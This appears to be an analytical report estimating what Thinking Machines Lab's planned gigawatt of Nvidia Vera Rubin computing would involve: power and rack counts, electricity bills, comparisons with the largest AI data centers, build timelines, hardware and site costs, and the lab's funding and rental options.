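The floor load is the least certain figure. Introl's *Why the NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 (Blackwell Ultra) Matters* says the previous generation's rack weighs 1,360 kilograms, with a footprint of 0.64 square meters, and that Nvidia publishes no official floor load. The Vera Rubin rack is unlikely to be much lighter. Many older halls have a raised floor, made of panels on short supports, and the technology services company AHEAD warns that racks of this kind often strain the floor's load rating.

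An old data hall would be a poor fit even with a strong floor and new plumbing. A hall with 10 megawatts for computers could run about 1,000 ordinary racks but only 44 Vera Rubin racks, so most of the floor would stay empty. An operator might accept that to get power quickly, but a gigawatt would take a hundred such halls, and the GPUs would be too scattered for a large training run.

Nvidia's design overview also lists a much higher power figure for the Vera Rubin cabinet, 330 kilowatts. This is probably the most the rack's electrical system can deliver. Huntington and Tu describe it as the rack's power capability, up from 145 kilowatts in the earlier design, and mention power shelves of 110 kilowatts each. Any three of the rack's four parallel feeds can carry the full load, and three such shelves deliver exactly 330 kilowatts. If a developer still reserved that much for every rack, a gigawatt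 of facility power would support only about 158,000 GPUs with the middle case's overheads.

Land is a smaller problem than power. Nvidia's example site, with about 263 megawatts of computing and cooling load, covers 157 acres and includes a 972,500-square-foot building. Four such sites would draw slightly more than a gigawatt and cover 628 acres, with 3.9 million square feet of buildings. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, occupies 875 acres for a planned 1.2 gigawatts, a similar amount of land per gigawatt.

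### A year's electricity

A site that drew one gigawatt all year would use 8.76 TWh. Real sites draw less because some equipment is always idle or under maintenance. In its database of AI data centers, Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60–80% of capacity. The 7 TWh estimate uses 80%, which is reasonable for a lab that is short of computing power and keeps its GPUs busy.

The $60 price is an assumption, so the table shows how the bill changes with others.

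| Average load | Electricity per year | At $60 per MWh | At $80 per MWh | At $100 per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.3 TWh | $315 million | $420 million | $526 million |
| 80% | 7.0 TWh | $420 million | $561 million | $701 million |
| 100% | 8.8 TWh | $526 million | $701 million | $876 million |

If the announced gigawatt covers only IT equipment, a PUE of 1.2 would raise every figure by a fifth, bringing the central estimate to 8.4 TWh and about $505 million.

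Electricity at $420 million a year comes to roughly $1,800 per GPU for 230,000 GPUs. Five years of it would cost about $2.1 billion, which is small compared with the cost of the hardware. A lab can therefore afford to pay well above the usual price to get power a year sooner, because expensive chips generate no revenue until they are connected.

Bloomberg Law's comparison of the one-gigawatt site to 750,000 homes is reasonably accurate. It implies that a home draws 1.33 kilowatts on average, or about 11,700 kilowatt-hours a year, while a typical US home uses roughly 10,500. At that lower rate, the site would use as much electricity as about 830,000 homes at full load and 670,000 at 80% load, and the published figure falls between the two.

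Other estimates of how many homes a gigawatt can power vary with their assumptions. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) equates a gigawatt with about a million homes. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) equates 177 gigawatts of gas plants with 65% of US homes, or about half a million homes per gigawatt. The lower figure may account for plants that do not run all the time.

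### How the plan compares with existing sites

In early November 2026, the largest operating AI data center was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). By the end of the month, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had expanded its Colossus 2 data center in Memphis from 946 to 1,246 megawatts of IT power, overtaking the Indiana site.

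The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest sites at the end of November. Computing is in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia's older H100 chips that would match a site's peak speed. The last two rows are calculations for the lab's planned gigawatt, using the middle case at MaxP.

| Site | IT power | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
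| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 769,000 |
| The lab's gigawatt, if facility power | 833 MW | about 2,000,000 |
| The lab's gigawatt, if IT power | 1,000 MW | about 2,400,000 |

The lab's gigawatt would rank third by power on either reading if it were all at one site. The exact rank is unreliable because Epoch AI expects about a fifth of its estimates to be off by more than a factor of 1.4.

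The lab would have more computing power than any single site had in November 2026, because the other sites use older or less powerful chips. This comparison uses a conversion of about 8.8 H100 equivalents per Rubin GPU, which is implied by the entry for a planned site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026).

That lead would probably be short, if it existed at all by the time the lab's systems were running. Epoch AI expects Google's Goodnight site in Texas to reach about 2 million H100 equivalents in October 2027 and Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million at the start of 2028. On December 6, 2026, Musk wrote that Colossus 2 would double its IT power in about 30 days. TMTPost's *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍* puts the doubled capacity at about 2.5 gigawatts. Epoch AI's November projection for the finished site was only 1,531 megawatts, so either Musk's plans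 have grown or his promise is optimistic.

The largest labs also spread their work over many sites. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* puts OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. One gigawatt would give Thinking Machines Lab the computing capacity of one frontier-scale site, a small fraction of what OpenAI expects to have.

### One campus or several

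The announcement would allow either a single campus or several smaller sites. The main reason to prefer one campus is large training runs, in which GPUs constantly exchange results. Nvidia's design limits the fiber links in the network that joins them to 500 meters. The largest such network in the overview connects 128 blocks of 16 racks, or about 147,000 GPUs, so a campus with 230,000 GPUs would need at least two networks and links between them.

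Training across distant campuses is possible but harder, because the links are longer and a run can fail in more places. Epoch AI expected most companies to keep each run in one data center through about 2027.

A fairly small site could still support serious training. At the middle case's density, 250 megawatts of facility power would run about 57,000 Rubin GPUs, equivalent to roughly 500,000 H100s. Meta's Prometheus had about that much computing power in late February 2026, when Epoch AI ranked it as the most powerful AI data center.

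Serving customers is much easier to divide among sites. A single rack can hold a model as large as Inkling, so different sites can answer different users without exchanging data. Distance matters little for chat and similar uses. Epoch AI estimates that a signal takes 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model takes around 10 seconds to write a thousand-word answer. Using several sites also keeps part of the service running if one fails.

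It is less clear whether one campus or several smaller sites would be easier to power and build. A single campus needs only one set of approvals, but it needs a place where the grid or a gas pipeline can support a full gigawatt. Smaller sites can use spare capacity wherever it exists. In Lordstown, Ohio, OpenAI's planned site of at most 0.3 gigawatts will probably use a substation that already serves a Foxconn factory, according to Epoch AI. But Lordstown has since banned future data centers, and a developer with several sites has to win over several communities. Small connections can also be slow. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, the average wait for 100 megawatts is seven years.

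If the lab rents its capacity, it seems more likely to use several sites than one, since it could take whatever data halls providers have ready. It would probably want one site large enough for its biggest training runs and could use the others to serve models and run experiments.

### How long construction and power take

The building is rarely the slowest part. Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, puts the time to build a data center's shell at 18–24 months in most US markets. When Epoch AI estimates opening dates from satellite images, it assumes by default that installing the racks, network and cooling takes about 150 days after the roof is finished. Installing the racks alone may take much less time. Huang said in his March keynote (Nvidia, *Transcript*, 2026) that installation time had fallen from two days to two hours, although he may have meant assembly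 at the factory.

Grid connections take longer. Lovely reports that the average US wait grew from 12–18 months in 2022 to four years or more in 2026. The utility has to study the new load, plan upgrades, order equipment and build lines before it can deliver the power. Large transformers take two to four years to arrive from most manufacturers, and backup generators have long lead times too. Requests have also piled up, and in April 2026 large customers were asking the main Texas grid for about 410 gigawatts.

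Developers have found several ways to start sooner:

- **On-site gas.** Abilene's developers planned to start with gas turbines on the site and connect to the grid later. Better Data Center Project counted 177 gigawatts of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centers.
- **Flexible demand.** A data center can agree to cut its load sharply when the grid is under strain, for about 1–5% of the year, in exchange for power it could not otherwise get.
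- **Simpler buildings.** Meta houses servers in tents that take three months to put up and run on jet-engine turbines, according to Morales (2026), in *Meta putting up tents across the US to house AI servers*.

A very large project can take years even with on-site generation. In August 2026 OpenAI announced an Ohio campus with 8 gigawatts of IT power and 10 gigawatts of new generation, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026). The campus's data centers are due to enter service in phases between 2028 and 2030.

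In November 2025, Epoch AI found that data centers took between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt of facility power, counting projected dates for unfinished sites. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. Epoch AI also forecast that five sites would reach that level between January and July 2026.

By the end of November 2026, New Carlisle and Colossus 2 were clearly past a gigawatt. Abilene, forecast for July, reached roughly a gigawatt on November 1, when Epoch AI raised its estimate of the site's IT power from 618 to 824 megawatts. Prometheus, forecast for May, and Microsoft's site near Atlanta, forecast for March, were still below a gigawatt even assuming a PUE of 1.4. Some of the shortfall may reflect revised estimates rather than slow building, but at least two of the five sites appear to be more than six months behind the forecast.

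At the construction speeds Epoch AI found, a data center started for the lab in March 2026, when the companies announced the partnership, would reach one gigawatt between March 2027 and late 2029. The first racks could start running much earlier, particularly in a hall that already had power and liquid cooling.

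## What one gigawatt costs, and what the Financial Times figure covers

Nvidia estimates that it makes about $40 billion in sales from each gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, and that the complete data center costs $50–60 billion. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave most of these figures, and few outside estimates are clearly independent of his. A rough check against rack prices suggests that the equipment could cost as little as $29 billion. The difference may arise because Nvidia counts only the power that reaches the GPU racks toward the gigawatt.

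The Financial Times' figure of tens of billions of dollars for the lab's chip supply is consistent with all of these equipment estimates, so it does little to narrow the range.

### What the Financial Times reported

The Next Web reported on March 11, 2026, the day after the announcement, that the Financial Times had put the value of the chip supply arrangement alone at "tens of billions of dollars". The Next Web's article doesn't give a source or method for the figure. The newspaper may have spoken to someone who knew the terms, or it may have multiplied one gigawatt by a published cost estimate. In the second case, its figure would only repeat what Huang had already said in public. The article also mentions Huang's estimate of up to $50 billion for a gigawatt of data center capacity, but doesn't say that the newspaper used it.

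"Tens of billions" literally means at least $20 billion and less than $100 billion. Since the figure is for chip supply, it presumably leaves out the building, the electricity and Nvidia's investment in the lab. It probably includes more than chips, because Nvidia sells Vera Rubin mainly as complete racks.

The companies have not confirmed any amount. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia makes ‘significant’ investment in Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines* (2026) states that the companies had revealed purchases of "billions of dollars' worth of hardware", but the announcement gives no price. The article was probably describing the one-gigawatt commitment loosely.

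Reuters added that, according to industry executives, a gigawatt of computing power can cost around $50 billion. That figure is much closer to Huang's estimate for a whole data center, though readers could easily mistake it for the price of the lab's chips.

### Equipment, data center and running costs

Coverage of the deal tends to run together several different sums. The table separates them, using Nvidia's estimates for the up-front costs.

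| | What it pays for | Amount for one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's equipment | GPUs, CPUs, the links within the racks and much of the network | About $40 billion, once |
| The whole data center | Nvidia's equipment, other computer equipment, land, power supply and building | $50–60 billion, once |
| Running costs | Electricity, staff and repairs | About $420 million a year for electricity alone |
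| Rent | A provider's charge for the use of a finished data center | Roughly $10–40 billion a year, depending on the contract |

In August 2026 Nvidia gave $40 billion as the one-time amount an operator pays it to equip a gigawatt. In October Huang gave the same figure for what the operator might earn from a gigawatt each year. He was speaking at a conference in Berlin, where he argued that a three-month delay to such a site would cost $10 billion in lost revenue, according to 中国证券报's *黄仁勋，算了一笔100亿美元的账* (2026).

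Even as an estimate of rent, $40 billion a year is high for a long contract. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, found that this rate matches the price of deals lasting three to six months. Contracts of five years or more cost between a quarter and just under half of that per year.

The up-front costs also cover things with very different lifespans. A site's land, power supply and building can outlast several sets of computers. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August 2026 that a planned site in Portsmouth, Ohio, could support multiple upgrade cycles over 20 years. An owner who wanted to keep a one-gigawatt site up to date would therefore have to pay for new equipment every few years, but not for a new building.

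### Huang's estimates since August 2025

| Date | Whole data center | Nvidia's products |
|---|---|---|
| August 27, 2025 | $50–60 billion | About $35 billion |
| November 19, 2025 | Not given | Hopper $20–25 billion; Grace Blackwell about $30 billion; Rubin "probably higher" |
| March 2026 | $50–60 billion | Not given |
| August 26, 2026 | $60 billion | Hopper $18 billion; Blackwell $25 billion; Vera Rubin $40 billion |
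| October 21, 2026 | Up to $50 billion | Not given |

The first estimate comes from Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), in which Huang put the cost of a gigawatt site at "$50 billion to $60 billion" and Nvidia's share at "about $35 billion, plus or minus". He did not say which generation of chips he meant, although he described a Rubin system in the same answer.

On the following earnings call (NVIDIA, 2025), he broke the figure down by generation. He said Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, was probably around $20 billion to $25 billion, and Grace Blackwell was around $30 billion. He said only that Rubin was "probably higher than that". The $35 billion figure from August would therefore fit Rubin better than Blackwell.

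In March 2026, the month of the lab's announcement, Huang said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026) that about $15–17 billion of the $50–60 billion pays for "land, power, and shell", meaning the site, its electrical supply and the building. The rest, $33–45 billion by subtraction, pays for computing, networking and storage, including any equipment from suppliers other than Nvidia.

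The most useful estimate for the lab's deal is from Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), because it is for Vera Rubin specifically. Kress and Huang both gave a figure of $40 billion per gigawatt, and Huang said the cost of a whole site had risen from about $30 billion to $60 billion in around five years. A few days later he put Nvidia's revenue from Vera Rubin at more than $40 billion per gigawatt, according to 东方财富网's *黄仁勋：VeraRubin平台可为英伟达带来每吉瓦超400亿美元的营收* (2026). His October figure for a whole site was lower, but he was using it to illustrate the cost of delay, and it is probably a round number.

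These estimates are too loose to show how much prices have risen. Between November 2025 and August 2026, Huang's figure for Blackwell fell from about $30 billion to $25 billion, and his figure for Hopper fell too. Nvidia had already sold large amounts of both, so the change more likely reflects a different way of counting than a different price. The lower Blackwell figure also makes the latest increase look larger, since Vera Rubin's $40 billion is 60% above it but only 33% above the older one.

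Nvidia also sells more of the equipment in a data center than it used to. Kress said the $40 billion covers the GPUs, the CPUs, the links within racks, the wider network and Groq chips. She called it a "revenue opportunity", which suggests it is the amount Nvidia could earn from a customer who bought the full range. Huang said on the same call that the vast majority of data centers will use only NVL72 racks, without Groq. A lab that mainly trains models could also leave out the Groq chips, but it might save little because it would probably use the spare power for more NVL72 racks.

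A buyer can also pay more than Nvidia receives, because companies such as Supermicro build and install versions of these racks and charge for that work.

Nvidia knows its prices and power ratings better than any outsider, so its estimates deserve some weight. But Huang gave several of them to investors, who would welcome a high figure for sales per gigawatt. He resigned between the Berlin speech on October 21, 2026, and the earnings call on November 17, 2026. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) described that call as the first since his departure. Kress is now interim chief executive, according to *英伟达财报电话会* (东方财富网, 2026). She presented the $40 billion figure herself in August, so it can be treated as the company's estimate and not just Huang's.

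### Estimates from outside Nvidia

The outside estimates may not be fully independent of Huang's own. Reuters did not name the industry executives it cited, and Huang may be one of them. In November 2025 Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, told Huang he had heard that Nvidia's share was between $25 billion and $40 billion per gigawatt. Arya did not say where the figures came from, and much of that range could come from Huang's own statements.

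Long rental contracts are better evidence because companies disclose them in filings. At the rates Cape Fear Advisors found, a five-year contract for a gigawatt would bring in between $50 billion and just under $100 billion. A provider would need roughly that much to recover a cost of $50–60 billion, plus interest and running costs, so the contracts are consistent with Huang's total. They can't confirm it, because providers' margins vary and many contracts presumably cover older chips.

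### Checking the total against rack prices

Nvidia does not publish a price for the NVL72 rack, but dividing its totals by the number of racks in a gigawatt gives an implied rack price to check for plausibility. The table does this division for the earlier estimate of $35 billion and the newer one of $40 billion.

| Racks per gigawatt | Basis | Price per rack at $35 billion | Price per rack at $40 billion |
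|---|---|---|---|
| 2,730 | Noetra, scaled up | $12.8 million | $14.7 million |
| 3,190 | Middle case, MaxP | $11.0 million | $12.5 million |
| 3,880 | Middle case, MaxQ | $9.0 million | $10.3 million |
| 4,410 | All power reaches the racks, MaxP | $7.9 million | $9.1 million |

Each price includes the rack's share of the network and any other Nvidia equipment on the site. Nvidia reported $51 billion in data center revenue for the quarter to October 2025, of which $8.2 billion, or 16%, came from networking. Some of that was for links inside the racks, so 16% is a fairly high estimate for the network outside them. Subtracting 16% from the $40 billion leaves $10.5 million per rack in the MaxP middle case, and $7.6 million if all the power reaches the racks.

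Prices for the previous generation suggest which price is more likely. In August 2025 Kress said that "a $3 million investment in GB200 infrastructure" could generate $30 million in revenue. That is a common estimate for the price of one GB200 NVL72 rack, though Kress did not say that $3 million buys one. If each rack draws about 142 kilowatts, as the GB300 version reportedly does, a gigawatt could power about 7,000 of them with no overhead. Nvidia's latest estimate of $25 billion per gigawatt of Blackwell then comes to $3.6 million a rack, or $3.0 million without networking.

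That is a very close match. With the middle case's overheads, the same gigawatt would power only about 5,100 racks, and each would have to cost $4.1 million, excluding networking. The Blackwell figures therefore fit best if Nvidia's gigawatt covers only the power that reaches the GPU racks and excludes cooling and other equipment.

Counting the same way for Vera Rubin gives a rack price of $7.6 million, about two and a half times the price of a GB200 rack. That seems plausible if, as Nvidia projects, each GPU does four times as much training work, since both racks have the same number of GPUs. The hardware cost of a given amount of training would then fall by more than a third. At $10.5 million a rack, it would fall by only 12%, which would be disappointing for a new generation. Some customers would still pay that much, because power is scarce and the improvement in inference is larger.

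Nvidia's plans for Portsmouth also suggest that it counts many racks per gigawatt. The company expects the first 4.25 gigawatts there to hold about 1.5 million GPUs in each generation of equipment. That is roughly 353,000 GPUs per gigawatt, or 4,900 racks of 72, far above the middle case. But OpenAI, which will use the site, may fill it with later chips than Rubin, so the plans are weak evidence about the Vera Rubin rack.

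If Nvidia's $40 billion buys 4,410 racks, the 3,190 racks in the middle case would cost the lab about $29 billion, including their share of the network.

But Huang's own words suggest he meant facility power. His August 2025 estimate was for "a gigawatt AI factory", which most listeners would take to mean the whole site. In November he said a "one gigawatt data center is one gigawatt of power". If so, the $40 billion applies directly to the lab's gigawatt, and each rack with its share of the network costs about $12.5 million. The price evidence fits the cheaper rack better, but that evidence depends heavily on one ambiguous remark about an older product.

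### Memory costs and Nvidia's price increases

Memory is the clearest reason to expect higher prices. Fully equipped, 3,190 racks would contain about 238 million gigabytes of GPU and CPU memory, so every $10 increase in the average price per gigabyte would add roughly $2.4 billion to the cost of making the racks.

Kress told investors in August 2026 that Nvidia faced "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and that prices would rise further in 2027. She expected this to reduce the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for what it sells. The margin was 75% in the quarter to July. She forecast 71–72% for the quarter ending in January 2027, then 72–73% for fiscal 2028, when price increases would take effect. In November, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing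 strategy for fiscal 2028.

Kress did not say how large the increases would be, but the margins give a rough idea:

- At a margin of 75%, $100 of sales costs Nvidia $25 to supply.
- At 71.5%, with prices unchanged, the same sales cost $28.50, which is 14% more.
- To bring the margin back to 72.5% at that cost, Nvidia would have to raise prices by about 4%.
- To restore the full 75%, it would have to raise them by 14%.

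On $40 billion of equipment, these increases would add between $1.5 billion and $5.6 billion. The increase for Vera Rubin could fall outside that range, because the margins are averages for the whole company and memory costs are still changing. Pressure on Nvidia's margins has also built more slowly than the company expected. Its gross margin for the quarter to October was almost 75%, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), compared with Kress's forecast of 74%.

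The timing is awkward for the lab because Nvidia's fiscal 2028 begins around the start of February 2027, just when the lab hopes to begin deploying its systems. A contract signed in March 2026 might have fixed the price, or it might have let Nvidia charge the price at delivery. The $40 billion estimate may also already include the increases, since Kress announced both on the same call.

Nvidia has little commercial reason to offer the discount a large customer might normally hope for, because it expects supply to fall short of demand at least until the end of fiscal 2028.

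### Purchases over several years, and "at least" one gigawatt

All these estimates assume that someone buys the whole gigawatt at today's prices. The partnership lasts several years, so the cost could be spread out. If the lab added 250 megawatts a year for four years, the equipment would cost about $10 billion a year by Nvidia's estimate. Later racks could be cheaper, as newer chips reduce demand for Vera Rubin, or more expensive if memory prices keep rising.

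The commitment is for "at least one gigawatt", so the deployment could also be larger. Each extra 100 megawatts would add about $4 billion of Nvidia equipment, or $5–6 billion for a complete site. If the lab stopped at half a gigawatt, the equipment would cost about $20 billion at Nvidia's estimate, which would still barely qualify as tens of billions of dollars.

### A range for the equipment and for the whole site

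The equipment for one gigawatt would probably cost between $29 billion and $46 billion, and the whole site between $44 billion and $66 billion.

| | Low | Nvidia's August 2026 estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's equipment | $29 billion | $40 billion | $46 billion |
| Everything else up front | $15 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Whole site | $44 billion | $60 billion | $66 billion |

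The low case assumes that Nvidia's $40 billion buys 4,410 racks, that the lab needs only 3,190, and that prices don't rise. For everything else, it uses the bottom of Huang's March range for land, power and building. This is a little optimistic, because it leaves nothing for storage or other equipment from other suppliers.

The high case applies the $40 billion to a gigawatt of facility power and adds a 14% price increase. It also includes $20 billion for everything else, which is the difference between Huang's August figures for the whole site and for Nvidia's products.

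A reasonable single estimate for the equipment alone is $40 billion, which Nvidia gave specifically for Vera Rubin. Rack prices suggest that this may be too high, but the coming price increases would raise the cost.

All three columns assume the lab's gigawatt is facility power. If it is IT power, the ranges rise by a fifth, to roughly $35–55 billion for the equipment and $53–79 billion for the whole site.

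## How a young company could pay for it

The money Thinking Machines Lab is publicly known to have raised would cover only a small part of the cost of a gigawatt. The gigawatt would cost about $8.4 billion a year over the working life of the equipment and buildings, before interest and staff. The lab raised about $2 billion in 2025 and an undisclosed amount from Nvidia in March 2026, and it was still negotiating another $5 billion in November. Press reports put its revenue between $100 million and a few hundred million dollars a year.

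Someone else would therefore have to pay for most of the hardware. Most likely, a cloud company or neocloud would buy the racks and the lab would rent them in stages, as it already does on a smaller scale. Nvidia's stake in the lab makes the lab easier to finance, but it also means Nvidia would provide some of the money for its own chips.

### What the lab has raised

| Date | Event | Amount | Valuation | Basis |
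|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Seed round | About $2 billion | $12 billion, including the new money | The lab's disclosure |
| Late 2025 | Talks that ended without a deal | Up to $5 billion | At least $50 billion | Press reports |
| March 2026 | Nvidia's investment | Not published | Not published | Joint announcement |
| September 2026 | Talks | $5–6 billion | At least $40 billion, before the new money | Press reports |
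| November 2026 | Talks | $5 billion | $40 billion, before the new money | Press reports |

The lab's $2 billion seed round valued it at $10 billion before the new money was added (the pre-money valuation) and $12 billion after. Reports differ because Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) gives the first figure and Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) gives the second. The Axios article also calls the round a record for seed funding. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led it. The other investors include Nvidia, AMD, Cisco, the trading firm Jane Street and the government of Albania, according to Sacra's company profile, *Thinking Machines*. Nvidia therefore owned part of the lab before it invested again in March 2026.

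The lab's next attempt to raise money, in late 2025, failed. It sought up to $5 billion at a valuation of at least $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars*. The Next Web's *Thinking Machines is in talks to raise $6bn, The Information reports* attributes the failure partly to departures. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in late 2025, and two other co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) describes several key employees leaving within a week.

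New fundraising talks became public on September 3, 2026. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* first gave the amount as at least $1 billion, which many other outlets repeated. The Information then revised the figure to $5–6 billion, as The Next Web pointed out. The venture firm Accel would lead the round, and Nvidia would supply about half the money, or $2.5–3 billion. These details came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had briefed its own investors. Andreessen Horowitz should know the terms well, but it also benefits if people believe the valuation is high.

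The talks were still going on two months later. *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (孙, 2026) cites a Business Insider report of November 6 that the lab was discussing a $5 billion round led by Accel at a pre-money valuation of $40 billion. On the same day, *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026) reported that the lab was still preparing the round and that a third of its team had left.

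The round had probably not closed by early December 2026, when news searches found no report that it had. Sacra's profile mentions a November 5 product launch but still gives $2 billion as the total raised. This is weak evidence, because that total also omits Nvidia's March investment.

If the lab raises $5–6 billion, its publicly known funding will total $7–8 billion, plus whatever Nvidia paid in March. It has already spent some of that money on staff and on training its models.

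The lab could not realistically pay for the whole gigawatt by selling shares. At a pre-money valuation of $40 billion, investors who put in $5 billion would own 11% of the company. Investors who put in $50 billion, enough for a complete site at the low end of Nvidia's estimates, would own 56%. But they would have little say in how the lab spent the money because, according to The Next Web, Murati holds voting control over the board on major decisions.

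### What the lab earns

Stephanie Palazzolo, one of The Information's reporters on the story, put the lab's annualized revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars, while TechCrunch's source put it at more than $100 million. Both could be right, since $300 million, for example, would fit either description. The Next Web, which compares the two reports, notes that people close to the business supplied the higher figure and that nobody has audited it. "Annualized" usually means a recent month multiplied by twelve, so a fast-growing company may have earned much less than its annualized revenue over the past year.

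To match the $8.4 billion yearly cost of a gigawatt, the lab's revenue would have to grow 84-fold if it is now $100 million a year, and seventeenfold even if it is $500 million. Revenue also has to cover the lab's staff and the computers it uses today.

Most of the lab's income comes from Tinker. The lab gives away the weights of its Inkling models and charges customers for the computing they use to train and run them. For Inkling 2 Small, it charges $1 per million tokens of output, according to 孙. At that price, bringing in $8.4 billion a year would require selling about 23 trillion output tokens a day, or roughly 2,800 tokens (about 2,000 words) for every person on Earth. The lab also charges for input and training, so it would not need to sell quite that much output, but its present products are far from able to pay for a gigawatt.

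AI companies commonly buy computing years before they have the revenue to pay for it, because they need it to build the models they hope to sell. Insufficient revenue today therefore need not rule the plan out. But investors and lenders would be relying on a forecast of revenue, and they would have little history to base it on because the lab has just begun its second generation of models.

### The cost per year

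An up-front price of $50 billion is hard to compare with annual revenue. The usual way to convert it is to divide the cost of each asset by the number of years it will be useful:

- $35 billion of Nvidia equipment over 5 years costs $7 billion a year.
- $15 billion of land, power supply and buildings over 15 years costs $1 billion a year.
- Electricity costs $0.42 billion a year.

The total is about $8.4 billion a year, based on Huang's August 2025 estimate of $35 billion for the up-front cost. The table shows the total under the other estimates.

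| Estimate | Equipment | Everything else | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low case | $29 billion | $15 billion | $7.2 billion |
| Huang, August 2025 | $35 billion | $15 billion | $8.4 billion |
| Nvidia, August 2026 | $40 billion | $20 billion | $9.8 billion |
| High case | $46 billion | $20 billion | $11.0 billion |

Since Nvidia's latest estimate may be too high, $8.4 billion is a reasonable middle figure.

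The assumed five-year life affects the yearly cost more than the exact price does. If newer chips made Vera Rubin uncompetitive after three years, the yearly cost would rise from $8.4 billion to $13.1 billion. If the racks stayed useful for seven years, it would fall to $6.4 billion. An owner that can use older machines, such as for serving small models cheaply, can plan on a longer life than a lab that needs the newest hardware for training.

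At an assumed rate of 8%, borrowing the whole $50 billion would cost $4 billion in interest in the first year. The interest would fall as the owner repaid the loan, averaging about $2.7 billion a year over the first five years. Including interest, the gigawatt would cost about $11 billion a year, not counting staff or repairs.

### What a gigawatt would cost to rent

Cloud companies usually quote a price for each GPU per hour. The yearly rent is:

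Rent = GPUs × hourly price × 8,760 hours

Renting the 230,000 GPUs in the middle case all year comes to about 2 billion GPU-hours, so each extra dollar per GPU-hour adds about $2 billion to the annual rent.

The same formula, run backwards, converts the yearly rates per gigawatt that Cape Fear Advisors found in providers' contracts into hourly prices. The table compares these prices with the owner's costs calculated above.

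| Price per GPU per hour | Rent per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| $4.20 | $8.4 billion | Owner's cost before interest and staff |
| $5.00 | $10 billion | Cheapest long contracts |
| $5.50 | $11 billion | Owner's cost with 8% interest |
| Just under $10 | Just under $20 billion | Most expensive long contracts |
| $20 | $40 billion | Contracts of three to six months |

These prices were not quoted for Rubin GPUs. Older chips each draw less power, so the same rate per gigawatt would mean a lower price per GPU. The cheapest contracts would barely cover the cost of new Vera Rubin systems, which suggests those contracts are for older hardware. A provider would probably want well above $5.50 to cover staff, repairs, profit and the risk that a young tenant stops paying.

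Renting the full gigawatt would therefore cost the lab more per year than owning it, but renting would let the lab start small. At the long-contract rates, 100 megawatts would cost between $1 billion and $2 billion a year. A $5 billion funding round could pay for two and a half to five years of that, but only three to six months of a full gigawatt.

### The lab's existing rentals

The larger of the lab's two known rentals is with Google Cloud, where it has been a customer since 2025. The capacity Google Cloud announced in April 2026 is for research, Tinker and training frontier models. In early tests on the GB300 NVL72 racks, the lab trained and served models twice as fast as on the previous generation of chips. Google Cloud attributed part of the gain to its network, which can quickly copy a model's weights between machines. Reinforcement learning involves constant copying because the machines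 that generate attempts need the latest version of the model. NVIDIA has described the lab running Tinker on these racks.

Google Cloud did not publish a price, but a source told TechCrunch that the deal was worth "single-digit billions" of dollars, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud inks AI infrastructure deal with Thinking Machines* (2026). Neither the source nor the company said how many years the deal covers. If it were worth $3 billion over three years, it would cover the rent on 50 to 100 megawatts at the long-contract rates.

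Even at $1 billion, the lowest single-digit-billion figure, the contract would equal half the lab's seed round. The commitment is therefore large compared with the money the lab is publicly known to have. The lab may be counting on raising more, or Nvidia's investment in March may have been large enough to cover the contract.

The other rental is the $65 million-a-year contract with Crusoe from September 2026. Crusoe's announcement, as reported in ServerNews' *Crusoe подписала соглашение с Thinking Machines Lab на $65 млн* (2026), describes a cluster of B200 servers reserved for the lab. The lab supplies the models and sets the requirements, and Crusoe operates and maintains everything else, with a guaranteed level of service. The cluster will run Inkling, two versions of the open GLM model, and the lab's fine-tuned versions of these models. The companies are also considering using it to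 generate synthetic data, which is model-written text for training. Myle Ott, who runs the lab's machine learning infrastructure, said that the service's scale and economics let the lab put money back into research.

At the long-contract rates, $65 million a year would rent roughly 3 to 7 megawatts. The actual amount may be smaller, since the price includes Crusoe's software and engineers. A gigawatt would cost about 130 times that $65 million each year. The contract is still important to Crusoe's service for running customers' models, because it brought the service's contracted annual revenue to just over $100 million.

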